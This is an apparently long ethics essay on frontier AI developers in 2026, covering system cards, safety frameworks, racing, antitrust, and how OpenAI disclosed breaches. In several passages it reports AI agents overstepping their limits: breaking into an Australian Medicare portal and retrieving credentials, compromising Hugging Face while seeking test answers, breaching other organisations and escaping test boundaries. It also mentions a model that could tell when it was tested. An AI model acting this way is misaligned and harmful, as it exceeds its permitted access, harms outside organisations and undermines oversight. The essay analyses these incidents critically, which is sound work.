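Robinson's job made him responsible for much of what the public knew about OpenAI's models. Whoever writes a system card usually has no power to stop a release. But customers use the card to decide whether to let a model into their systems, and researchers and officials use it to judge whether the developer is being careful. Hardly any of them can repeat the tests. Because they rely on the card, its writer owes them a duty of candour much like the one a chief executive owes a board.

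The author should give unfavourable findings the same prominence as favourable ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does fairly well on this, since its opening summary includes the company's reduced ability to monitor the model as one of seven points. The author should also draw conclusions no stronger than the tests support. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* objects to drawing broad conclusions about alignment from tests of everyday tasks, where a model may have little reason to misbehave. This is a good objection to the claim that a model is well aligned, but it has less force against the narrower claim that Astra broke rules less often than Sol in the same tests.

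OpenAI's advertising went further than either claim. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, contrasts the company's description of Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" with the system card, which Transformer found worrying. OpenAI's safety overview compares Astra only with the company's own earlier models, so it cannot show how Astra compares with other developers' models. The person who writes a system card may not control the slogan, but she knows better than almost anyone whether the evidence supports it, and she should object if it doesn't.

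A developer should state a model's limitations in the card from the start, and a launch timetable is a poor reason to leave them out. On 9 September, six days after the release began, OpenAI expanded its account of what the alignment tests could not show. It added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and that readers should take into account the signs that Astra could tell when it was being tested. On 22 September, it corrected some health results that had come from a wrongly configured test. OpenAI deserves credit for listing these changes at the top of the card, but anyone who decided to use Astra before 9 September did so without the fuller warning.

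An author may leave out details that would help an attacker. The framework allows OpenAI to redact results for safety or to protect intellectual property. The safety reason is easier to accept, because readers can judge a safeguard's weakness without instructions for exploiting it. Protecting a trade secret can justify withholding a method, but not the fact that a test went badly.

A system card's author also does not have to include her opinion of the company. Robinson could honestly report test results while doubting the culture that produced the model, but he could not honestly put his name to a conclusion he believed was false, such as that the safeguards were sufficient. In his published criticism, he objects to OpenAI's pace and habits but does not claim that the system cards were false. If he had doubted a card's conclusions, telling readers after he resigned would have been too late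 for those who had already relied on the card.

### What the law requires

Laws in California and the European Union now govern safety frameworks at the largest developers. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Most do this by following a voluntary code of practice. Developers that sign the code commit to writing and following a safety framework, and to publishing a summary of it where that is needed to deal with the risks.

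OpenAI meets both sets of rules with its newer Frontier Governance Framework and keeps the Preparedness Framework for practices that go further (OpenAI, 2026). The Frontier Governance Framework covers much smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. Its top level for cyber attacks is worded almost identically to the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold, but the consequences are different. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level. The promise to halt development until a Critical standard exists appears only in the Preparedness Framework.

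OpenAI's strictest promise is therefore outside the document it designated for compliance with California law. A prosecutor could argue that the promise still counts, because OpenAI says the two frameworks together describe its practices, and because the Act also forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. That argument might fail, and California can fine a developer at most $1 million per violation. A fine of that size would hardly affect the decision of the company in the invented example, which stood to earn $2 billion.

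Developers can also change their frameworks. OpenAI has to present important changes to the board's Safety and Security Committee for oversight, and has committed to publishing them with its reasons within 30 days. A developer that finds a promise too burdensome can therefore lawfully withdraw it, as long as it does so publicly and before breaking it.

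## Anthropic's dropped promise to pause and the duties of competitors

In February 2026, Anthropic publicly withdrew its pledge, made in September 2023, to stop training more powerful models whenever its safeguards fell behind its ability to build them. It had not yet broken the pledge, but argued that one company could not sensibly promise this while its rivals were free to carry on. That argument is sometimes sound, but a company that relies on it also has to show what it has done to get its rivals to stop.

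### Four promises compared

Anthropic (2023) modelled the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each AI Safety Level set out the safeguards that a model with certain dangerous abilities would need, and Anthropic committed to pausing training or delaying release if it could not meet them in time. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In a footnote, it added that other companies' dangerous models did not justify dangerous models of its own. It said it might loosen its rules substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only after consulting governments and making its case in public as far as it could.

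In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic told the British government that the commitment to pause was perhaps the "most notable aspect" of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and that it was adopting the policy unilaterally. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

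Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated what the company would do regardless of its rivals from what it recommended for the whole industry. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, some of these recommendations had been Anthropic's commitments under the old policy. The company now promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it loses the lead or can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until it is at least as safe as they are. Neither situation covers a close race in which one company is careless, which is when a promise to wait would hurt Anthropic most. Version 3.4, which took effect in July, still included an appendix on competitors.

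In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made a different promise, which was to stop competing with and start assisting any careful project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years. OpenAI would itself judge whether a rival was careful enough to deserve help, so it could easily avoid keeping the promise.

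OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to reduce its own requirements in an area of risk if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capabilities in that area and weaker safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival did and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. The Safety Advisory Group already considers other companies' releases when it judges whether OpenAI's safeguards are sufficient, so a rival's careless release could lead the group to accept weaker safeguards without any formal adjustment.

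| Text | Main promise | What a rival's conduct changes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | Stop competing and assist | A careful rival close to AGI triggers the promise |
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 | Pause if safeguards fall behind | Nothing, except in an extreme emergency |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Put safeguards in place before releasing a High model | A careless rival may justify weaker safeguards |
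| Anthropic's policy, 2026 | Delay if well ahead, or if all close rivals are careful | One careless rival close behind removes the duty to delay |

Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to OpenAI's clause on rivals when it first appeared, and they had good reason to. If several developers adopted such a clause, each could stay slightly safer than the least safe developer while they all lowered their standards. The clause may not last, because OpenAI is rewriting the framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

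### When a company may withdraw a public promise

Anthropic has a reasonable reply to the charge that it broke its word. When it announced the 2023 policy, it called the commitments its "current best guess" and said the board could change them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anyone who relied on the pledge could have known it might change. Anthropic also published its reasons for the new version, and by its own account it acted before its models reached the levels at which the old rules would have been hardest to keep.

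But the power to amend a promise doesn't include the power to cancel it for just any reason. In 2023 Anthropic told readers to expect mostly incremental changes and described the kind of emergency that would justify larger ones. There was no such emergency in February 2026. Anthropic acknowledged in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others go ahead without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen". It had also already addressed dangerous competitors in the 2023 footnote.

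Ordinarily, only the person who received a promise can release someone from it. The public can't do that, but Anthropic's promise to pause was still more than a statement of its plans, because other people acted on it. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that the principles behind such policies helped to shape early AI laws. Anthropic could not ask everyone who had acted on the promise for permission to drop it, but it owed them a good reason, a plain account of what it was giving up, and enough warning to do something about the gap this left.

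Anthropic gave little warning of the change, because it announced the new policy on the day it took effect. The announcement wasn't plain either, since it explained the restructuring at length without using the word "pause". In return, Anthropic offered other measures, including reports on its models' risks every three to six months and outside review of some of those reports. The public will learn more from these measures than from the old policy, but they don't oblige anyone to stop.

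Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in that announcement. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. American politics had turned against regulation, and one company might not be able to meet the strictest requirements alone. For example, the research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

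These reasons justify revising the requirements but only weakly support giving up the pause. If Anthropic could not meet a requirement, the pledge already called for it to stop until it could, and stopping remains possible however difficult the safeguards are. Unclear test results are also a weak reason to give up the pause, since Anthropic says it has responded to them by taking precautions. The case for withdrawal therefore rests on the claim in version 3.0 that if a careful company stopped alone, the least careful developers would set the pace of development and the world would be less safe.

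### What competition permits

Competition changes how people may treat one another. A company may take a rival's customers and even put it out of business, although it is usually wrong to ruin a stranger's livelihood for gain.

The business writer Albert Carr explained this by comparing business to poker, in "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?" (1968). Nobody at a poker table counts bluffing as lying, because all the players know the rules and chose to play. Carr thought executives could likewise bluff within the law and still be decent people in private life. This might excuse an AI company that leaves a rival guessing about its next release, but not one that endangers people outside the industry, who never agreed to play. Applbaum would deny that even the players consent to a bluff just because they expect it.

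The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that executives work for the shareholders and should make as much money for them as they can within the law and ethical custom. In his view, an executive who spends company money on reducing pollution further than the law or the company's interests require is in effect taxing the shareholders for a cause of her own choosing, when dealing with pollution is the government's job. This works only if the government does that job, and Anthropic complained in February that the American government had been slow to act. Friedman's argument also has less force at Anthropic and OpenAI, whose shareholders invested in public benefit corporations.

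Joseph Heath's market failures approach, set out in *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014), gives a more precise answer because it starts from the reason for allowing competition. Rival bakers would all earn more if they agreed to keep prices high, but the law prevents such a deal so that they keep undercutting each other and customers get cheaper bread. Heath argues that companies may compete because of such benefits. This permission doesn't cover profits that a company can make only because a market has failed, such as savings from dumping waste on its neighbours, even where the law allows them. He also holds that companies should not oppose regulation that would correct these failures.

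Under Heath's approach, AI developers may compete on price and model quality, but they may not win customers by saving on safety when strangers bear the risk. According to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring of its models requires about 20 per cent extra computing power. A rival that went without monitoring could charge less or train faster, and would profit from putting people who were not its customers at risk.

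The approach can't forbid all such risks, since that would rule out delivery vans, which endanger pedestrians. Road laws and insurance give people a rough idea of how much danger a van may impose. No comparable standards exist for a catastrophe whose damage no company could pay for, so a developer can't assume its own risk is acceptable just because its competitors impose a similar one.

### How four careful firms can reach a bad result

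A defender of racing could accept Heath's rule and still argue that stopping alone would leave outsiders worse off. Suppose four firms are racing to build a powerful system and together create a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe. If one stops, the risk falls only to 18 per cent, because the others carry on. If all four stop, it falls to 5 per cent, and the remaining risk comes from developers elsewhere.

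Suppose also that each firm does some good, such as helping to discover medicines, and that its chief executive values this as highly as removing 3 percentage points of risk. She gives everyone's interests equal weight. The table measures the good and the risk in points.

| | Good done by the firms | Risk | Good minus risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four continue | 12 | 20 | −8 |
| One stops | 9 | 18 | −9 |
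| All four stop | 0 | 5 | −5 |

Each chief executive compares the first two rows and continues, because stopping would give up 3 points of good to remove 2 points of risk. She is neither mistaken nor selfish. But the others reason the same way, and they all end up at −8 when they could have had −5.

The four firms also do more harm together than the sum of their separate contributions. Each can truthfully say that it adds only 2 points of risk, which makes 8 for all four, but together they add 15, and no firm counts the other 7. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that it is a mistake to judge an act only by its own effects, because it may be wrong as one of a set of acts that together cause harm. OpenAI's clause on rivals invites this mistake because its only test is whether OpenAI's own adjustment would meaningfully increase the total. By Parfit's argument,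 a chief executive's responsibility extends beyond her firm's 2 points, though this doesn't show that one firm should stop alone.

Small changes to the numbers can reverse her decision. If she valued her firm's good work at 1 point instead of 3, she ought to stop regardless of what the others did. She would find it hard to estimate that figure fairly, especially if her company is about to sell shares to the public.

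If she stopped, the other firms might also follow. Let q be the chance that all of them would. The expected result of stopping is then q × (−5) + (1 − q) × (−9), which is better than −8 if q is more than one in four. The spread of safety frameworks after 2023 is some evidence that developers copy one another, but it is weak evidence that they would copy a pause, because a rival gives up far less by publishing a framework than by stopping training.

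Anyone who uses the race argument therefore needs evidence that rivals would carry on, that they would be less careful, and that her own firm does enough good by staying in the race to justify the risk it adds. Anthropic offered a forecast in February. OpenAI has since said it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September to focus on safety, despite losing ground to competitors, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. The pause shows that a leading company can stop temporarily without an agreement, but it doesn't show whether this made the public safer.

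### The duty to seek agreement

A chief executive who says she would stop if her competitors did takes on a duty to help get them to stop. Otherwise, she could use her inability to stop alone as an excuse forever. She should say publicly on what terms she would stop, let outsiders check that her company is keeping to them, and support laws that would bind both her company and its competitors. She should also avoid exaggerating how close her rivals are, since that gives everyone a reason to hurry.

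An agreement would need checks even among well-meaning people. Once all four firms in the example had stopped, one that secretly resumed might add less than 3 points of risk to the remaining 5, which would again give its chief executive a respectable argument for going ahead.

Judged by the four questions set out earlier, permission to keep racing is at best temporary. Societies allow competition for purposes that do not include endangering strangers. It also matters whether any regulator knows enough about all the firms, and has enough authority over them, to weigh the danger that each firm leaves out of its own decisions. People at risk might accept a careful firm staying in the race while it worked openly for a joint stop, but they would have little reason to accept this from a firm that made no such effort. The permission should lapse when the other firms are ready to stop. Anthropic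 did at least state in version 3.0 some conditions under which it would wait.

### The attempts to slow down in 2026

Employees published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in July. The Irish Times reported that pressure from staff grew in early September and that some urged their executives to pause development. On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on developers to improve their models more slowly. He worried that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and that agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could soon do far more damage. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that even an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

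Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's. The evaluators check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* reports that he expects compliance to be hard to verify.

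Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Embedded evaluators can watch a training run as it happens instead of reading about it in a system card, which addresses the fear that other companies will cheat. But Amodei describes evaluators who check and report, and does not mention any power to stop a run. Their value would depend on who received their reports and what the recipients could do.

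Amodei's call for a joint slowdown fulfilled much of the duty to seek agreement. He would have been in a stronger position a year earlier, when Anthropic still had its own pledge to pause and could have challenged other companies to match it.

Altman endorsed the essay and said OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators. He had already told staff that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become normal until the industry had recognised safety standards. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk also supported Amodei. But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, and that companies could instead keep new abilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about dangers inside the laboratories, where the attack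 on Hugging Face began.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that the industry did not need a joint slowdown. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns, ETV Bharat reported in September. A company can delay an unsafe product by itself, but that doesn't solve the problem in the example, where each firm has a good reason to continue.

Donald Trump objected that slowing down would let China get ahead, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). In the example, his objection means that the 5 per cent risk from other developers would grow while the four firms paused. If that risk rose above 8 per cent, a joint pause would do more harm than good. The objection is serious against a long halt, but weaker against a slowdown that leaves American companies ahead. Amodei shares the concern, and wants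 tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips and better protection against model theft.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller developer Cohere, suspected the leading companies' motives and warned that calls for stricter safety could help them keep their lead by letting them write the rules for everyone else. His suspicion is a good reason not to let the leading companies choose the standards alone, but it doesn't show that the standards are unnecessary.

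### What antitrust law allows

Competition law forbids rivals to agree to produce less, because such deals usually harm customers. Lawyers have warned that a joint slowdown could count as such a deal. Amodei asked the US government to consider an exemption for cooperation on safety. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, thought none was needed. He told reporters that OpenAI had been working for several weeks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on a safety framework, but he gave no details, according to InfoCom.

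The two men may both be right, if they had different kinds of agreement in mind. American courts often let competitors set common technical standards, but they are much more suspicious of agreements to limit competition, even in the name of safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, whose code puts public safety first. The society had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court held that the society could not defend the ban by arguing that competition was dangerous, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Shared tests for dangerous abilities would therefore carry fairly little legal risk, while a private agreement to cap the speed of progress would be legally risky.

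Antitrust law generally allows competitors to petition the government together. So an executive who fears that a private agreement would be illegal can still join her rivals in asking Congress for a rule that binds them all.

### What had been done by December

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on advanced AI. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit described it as voluntary and legally unenforceable. The accord could help companies trust one another's safety claims, but audits and committees don't commit them to developing AI more slowly.

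Later in the autumn, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold. The first test would be whether people can monitor a system's behaviour well enough. RBC-Ukraine reports that OpenAI presented common thresholds as a way to keep cautious companies from losing out commercially. OpenAI said it would rather give up superintelligence than risk losing control of humanity's future. But it did not say how much more intelligent than people AI could become before human control was in danger, so developers still had no agreed point at which to stop.

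*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed principles for AI legislation and described voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken towards them. By September, two bipartisan efforts were under way in Congress, and OpenAI reportedly supported both. The FRONTIER Act would require independent evaluators to test new models. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were working on another bill, which would let the commerce secretary put models through safety tests before release.

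### Anthropic's draft bill

If only a government can stop every competitor, a company's lobbying affects the race as much as the models it trains. In autumn 2026, Anthropic privately circulated a draft federal bill, which leaked. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, objected that the bill would make it extremely difficult to stop a dangerous developer.

By his account, the federal government could halt training under the bill only if the commerce secretary personally approved a detailed case and took it to one court in Washington. The government would have to show that the risk was imminent, explain how and when the model could cause a catastrophe, and prove that no milder measure would work. The judge would not have to defer to the regulator. An order would expire after 45 days, and the government would then have to prove its case again. Wiblin was unsure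 whether a credible 10 per cent chance of human extinction in the following year would count as imminent.

The bill would also stop states from requiring developers to publish safety plans, report incidents or undergo independent evaluation. That would undo most of the main AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. Another clause listed the states' power to halt a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The leaked text did not connect this clause to the part that overrides state law, but Wiblin could see no reason to include it except to override that power.

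Anthropic's head of federal affairs published a long defence. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better, and he attributed the problem to communication. The company said it would rewrite the part on state laws. As Wiblin understood the revision, states could set standards for evaluators and regulate kill switches, but they still could not halt training or release.

Wiblin offers a sympathetic explanation for the draft. Some officials in the Trump administration have been very hostile to Anthropic, and might use a broad power to halt models to extract political concessions while ignoring real dangers. This is a good reason to involve a judge and make orders expire, but not to give one member of that administration the sole power to request an order. An official who would misuse the power against one company might also refuse to use it against another. Wiblin suggests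 letting state attorneys general petition the same court, which would keep a single national standard and a judge's check without relying on one official.

Heath's rule against opposing regulation allows a company to argue for better regulation, and a national law could treat rivals more evenly than differing state laws. But this draft would have removed duties that already bound developers in exchange for a federal power that officials could seldom use. Anthropic had given up its pledge to pause, arguing that no company could solve the problem alone, so its policy staff had a special reason to protect every authority that could stop all the companies at once. The staff should also have published the draft, because the people it would have left less protected could not object until someone leaked it.

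## The Medicare and Hugging Face breaches and the duty to tell those affected

Anthropic's draft bill would have stopped states from requiring developers to report incidents. Such incidents occurred in 2026, when agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. An OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August but did not tell the agency that runs the portal until 10 September.

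### Four incidents compared

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline of the breach, much of it drawn from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that an Australian minister released to parliament in November. OpenAI had given a research question to an experimental agent running without the usual safeguards. The question concerned government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). Early on 19 June Canberra time (still 18 June in the United States), the agent got into the portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that anyone's medical records were accessed.

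OpenAI's security team found the breach while reviewing billions of past runs. At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, Canberra time, the company emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Its staff saw the email the next afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reported that Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, then revealed the breach himself and by 24 September was complaining that OpenAI had taken too long.

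OpenAI's agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's platform between 11 and 13 July while looking for the answers to a security test. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent had attacked it and that it had told law enforcement, but it did not know whose agent was responsible. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer to ask whether its own data was safe. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to connect the attack to the company's agents on 20 July. They told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

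Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, the Anadolu Agency reported. Google confirmed in September that an agent had entered another organisation's system during a test in May.

| | Breach | Developer knew | Victim told | Public told | Who spoke first in public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Medicare | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | By 24 September | Australia's prime minister |
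| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July (attack), 21 July (OpenAI's part) | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | By 30 July | Unclear | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Google | May | By September | Unclear | September | Unclear |

OpenAI told Hugging Face within a day of making the connection but took at least 29 days to tell Services Australia. The difference is partly innocent, because the July alert concerned agents that were still active, while the Medicare breach was an old event in an enormous review. But Services Australia depended more on OpenAI's warning, since it knew nothing of the breach, whereas Hugging Face already knew that somebody had attacked it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according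 to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

When a company "knew" also depends on who inside it knew. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June, staff investigated another alert about agents in a security test and advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the agents' communications in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings the company missed. OpenAI's staff could not have learned from any of them that Hugging Face would be the victim, but escalating them might have prevented the attack. An engineer who sees an agent cross a boundary can seldom judge who outside the company needs to know. Her duty is to report it to someone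 who can, and managers must make sure there is such a person. OpenAI has since promised to settle who decides on notices to affected parties.

### Three separate duties

A developer whose agent breaks into someone's system has a duty to tell the injured party, inform the authorities, and warn others exposed to the same fault. These duties have different purposes and need different messages.

The duty to tell the injured party comes from ordinary morality. A driver who dents a parked car is expected to leave a note, whatever her job. The developer has a stronger duty because it holds the logs, which are often the only full record of what its agent took or changed. The victim needs those details quickly to fix the vulnerability, replace passwords and check for damage.

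Authorities need to know because they can investigate, compel answers and see patterns across many victims. After Hugging Face reported a crime by an unknown attacker, and until investigators had OpenAI's evidence, they might look for a human criminal who did not exist.

Others exposed to the same fault may need a warning even if nobody has attacked them. OpenAI promptly warned one supplier, JFrog. On 5 July, OpenAI staff found that agents had taken control of a piece of JFrog's software, and they reported the flaw the next day. JFrog's other customers were also at risk.

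In the Medicare case, OpenAI relied on one email to one agency's tip inbox to do all of this. It did not contact the national coordinators, whose job includes warning other agencies, even though its agents had visited other Australian sites. IT-Online lists the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, Victoria's health department and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The cases varied in seriousness. At the institute, the agents tried and failed to get past access controls, and the data they downloaded appears to have been public already. Even a failed attempt can show that an organization's security needs checking.

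The public should also be told about a breach, though usually later. Australian officials worried that OpenAI would announce the Medicare breach before they were ready, and it was fair for them to want the flaw fixed first. Once a flaw is fixed, that reason for delay no longer applies. A developer should agree on a disclosure date with the victim. Even if the victim wants the breach kept secret, the developer must still tell people whose own data or safety is at stake.

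### Which reasons for delay count

Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI's response "was not good enough". He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone, and had learned that it was better to inform people "even with partial information".

The most defensible reason for delay is to confirm the facts. A false alarm wastes a victim's time, and a company that has just found one breach among billions of runs needs to check that it is real, which might take hours or a few days. Uncertainty can also justify cautious wording, but the company can tell victims what it believes happened long before it has confirmed it.

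The wait also achieved little in the Medicare case. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the agent accessed credentials, such as passwords and keys. Its apology of 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), reproduced in part by IT-Online, listed credentials among the things the agent had retrieved. After four weeks of checking, the first notice was still wrong on a point that a security team would act on at once. An early notice followed by corrections would have served Services Australia better.

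Other organisations have disclosed breaches before finishing their investigations. Monash IVF, an Australian fertility company, found that intruders had entered its systems on 1 and 2 December. According to iTnews' *Monash IVF says hackers used social engineering to copy patient data*, it told the stock exchange, the privacy regulator and the national cyber centre while its investigation was at an early stage, and apologised to patients. It did not say how many people were affected or whether it had fixed the flaw. Monash was the victim of its breach and had more to lose from delay, but its information was no more complete than OpenAI's in August. OpenAI had itself disclosed the Hugging Face breach in stages. It acknowledged its own role on 21 July and later reported that more outside services were affected than it had first said, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details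 on AI Model Test Escape* (2026).

Security is a good reason to keep some details from the public, because publishing how an agent got into a portal before the owner has repaired it would help others get in the same way. The same risk makes it more urgent to tell the owner, who is the only one able to repair it. A developer therefore can't use security to justify not telling the victim, except in the rare case where the police ask it to wait.

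Legal exposure is a harder matter, because the risk is real and lawyers are supposed to think about it. In August, the Office of the Alabama Attorney General (2026) subpoenaed OpenAI over the July intrusion, and the subpoena also covered its board members and employees. The Office of Rep. Casar published an oversight letter from Congress on the same incident. Australia's government is considering whether the Medicare breach broke the country's laws. A company's lawyer may advise on how to word a notice, preserve evidence and avoid admitting more than the facts support. She may not advise silence to keep the victim from ever suing. That would let the developer escape the consequences of a wrong because only the developer knew about it, and no victim could reasonably accept that.

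A developer's reputation should not affect whether or when it tells a victim. The evidence that it did at OpenAI is disputed. Fortune reported in September that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki site earlier in the year, and that the company confirmed this only after Reuters had revealed it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressed employees, but the denial, as Fortune describes it, did not address the claim about executives. If the employees are right, this was a worse failure than the Medicare delay, because Kwon's explanation about gathering facts would not account for it.

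In the filtering model, the person who decides whether to notify a victim should have legal exposure and reputation in her excluded set E, just as a safety reviewer has revenue in hers. The company's lawyers and press officers can weigh legal exposure and reputation when they draft the statement. This division works only if someone else decides whether to notify, such as a head of security with the right to go straight to the board's safety committee.

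A company could avoid a duty to tell those affected by not looking for breaches. Delaware's courts closed the equivalent gap for directors in the Caremark line of cases by requiring a good-faith effort to have a reporting system. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI's large search after July goes back to November 2025, and Information Age reports that it costs more than $500,000 a day. By October the company had notified more than 100 organisations. OpenAI deserves credit for the search, without which the Medicare breach would not have come to light, but it began this search after Hugging Face's announcement had brought OpenAI's agents under suspicion.

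### Medicine, aviation and computer security

Other professions have had decades to work out what people owe those they harm by mistake. Each of the three comparisons fits one of the duties best.

Medicine has the closest parallel to the duty to tell the injured party, because a patient under anaesthetic knows as little about an error as Services Australia knew about the agent. In England, a regulation in force since 2014 requires hospitals to tell a patient about a serious safety incident as soon as reasonably practicable. The hospital must give a true account of what it knows at that date, explain what further enquiries it will make, and apologise. This addresses Kwon's problem, because the first account is expected to be incomplete. Under English law, an apology is not in itself an admission of negligence.

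Aviation is best at warning others. In October 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misread an ambiguous instruction and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. In 1976, the American aviation regulator and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, and NASA removes the pilot's name before sharing the lesson.

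AI developers have no comparable channel, although their agents can fail in similar ways. OpenAI reported separate incidents in which its models had gone beyond their test boundaries at outside evaluators, including Britain's AI Security Institute (OpenAI). A confidential system could collect such cases, and near misses like the failed attempts at the Australian institute, before they became breaches. Such a system would be a poor model for handling the breaches themselves, because the aviation scheme excludes accidents and crimes, and it protects the pilot who reports but not the airline from passengers who want compensation. An engineer who reports her own mistake should have that protection, but her employer should still be accountable to the victim.

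Computer security has a custom called coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw tells the maker privately, gives it time to fix the flaw, and then publishes. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, normally allows 90 days, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw. OpenAI followed this custom well with JFrog.

OpenAI followed the same custom with Services Australia, although it did not fit the situation. The email's subject was a "security vulnerability", and OpenAI sent it to the inbox for outsiders reporting flaws. An outside researcher who reports a weakness is helping the agency and can wait for an answer, but OpenAI's agent had already broken in, run commands and left a file behind. A senior person needed to tell the agency, by telephone if necessary, that a break-in had taken place. Treating the break-in as a flaw OpenAI had discovered may also help explain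 why nobody at the company thought a month was too long, though no document released so far shows this.

### Whether candour raises liability

Evidence from hospitals suggests that admitting a mistake need not lead to more legal claims, though lawyers have traditionally feared it would. The best-known evidence comes from the University of Michigan's hospitals, which in 2001 began telling patients about errors and offering compensation where the care had been at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that new claims had fallen from about 7 to 4.5 a month for every 100,000 patient visits and lawsuits from about 2.1 to 0.75, and that costs had also fallen. Claims were declining elsewhere in Michigan too, so the programme may not explain the whole drop, but a later study of Massachusetts hospitals also found that such programmes did not make liability worse.

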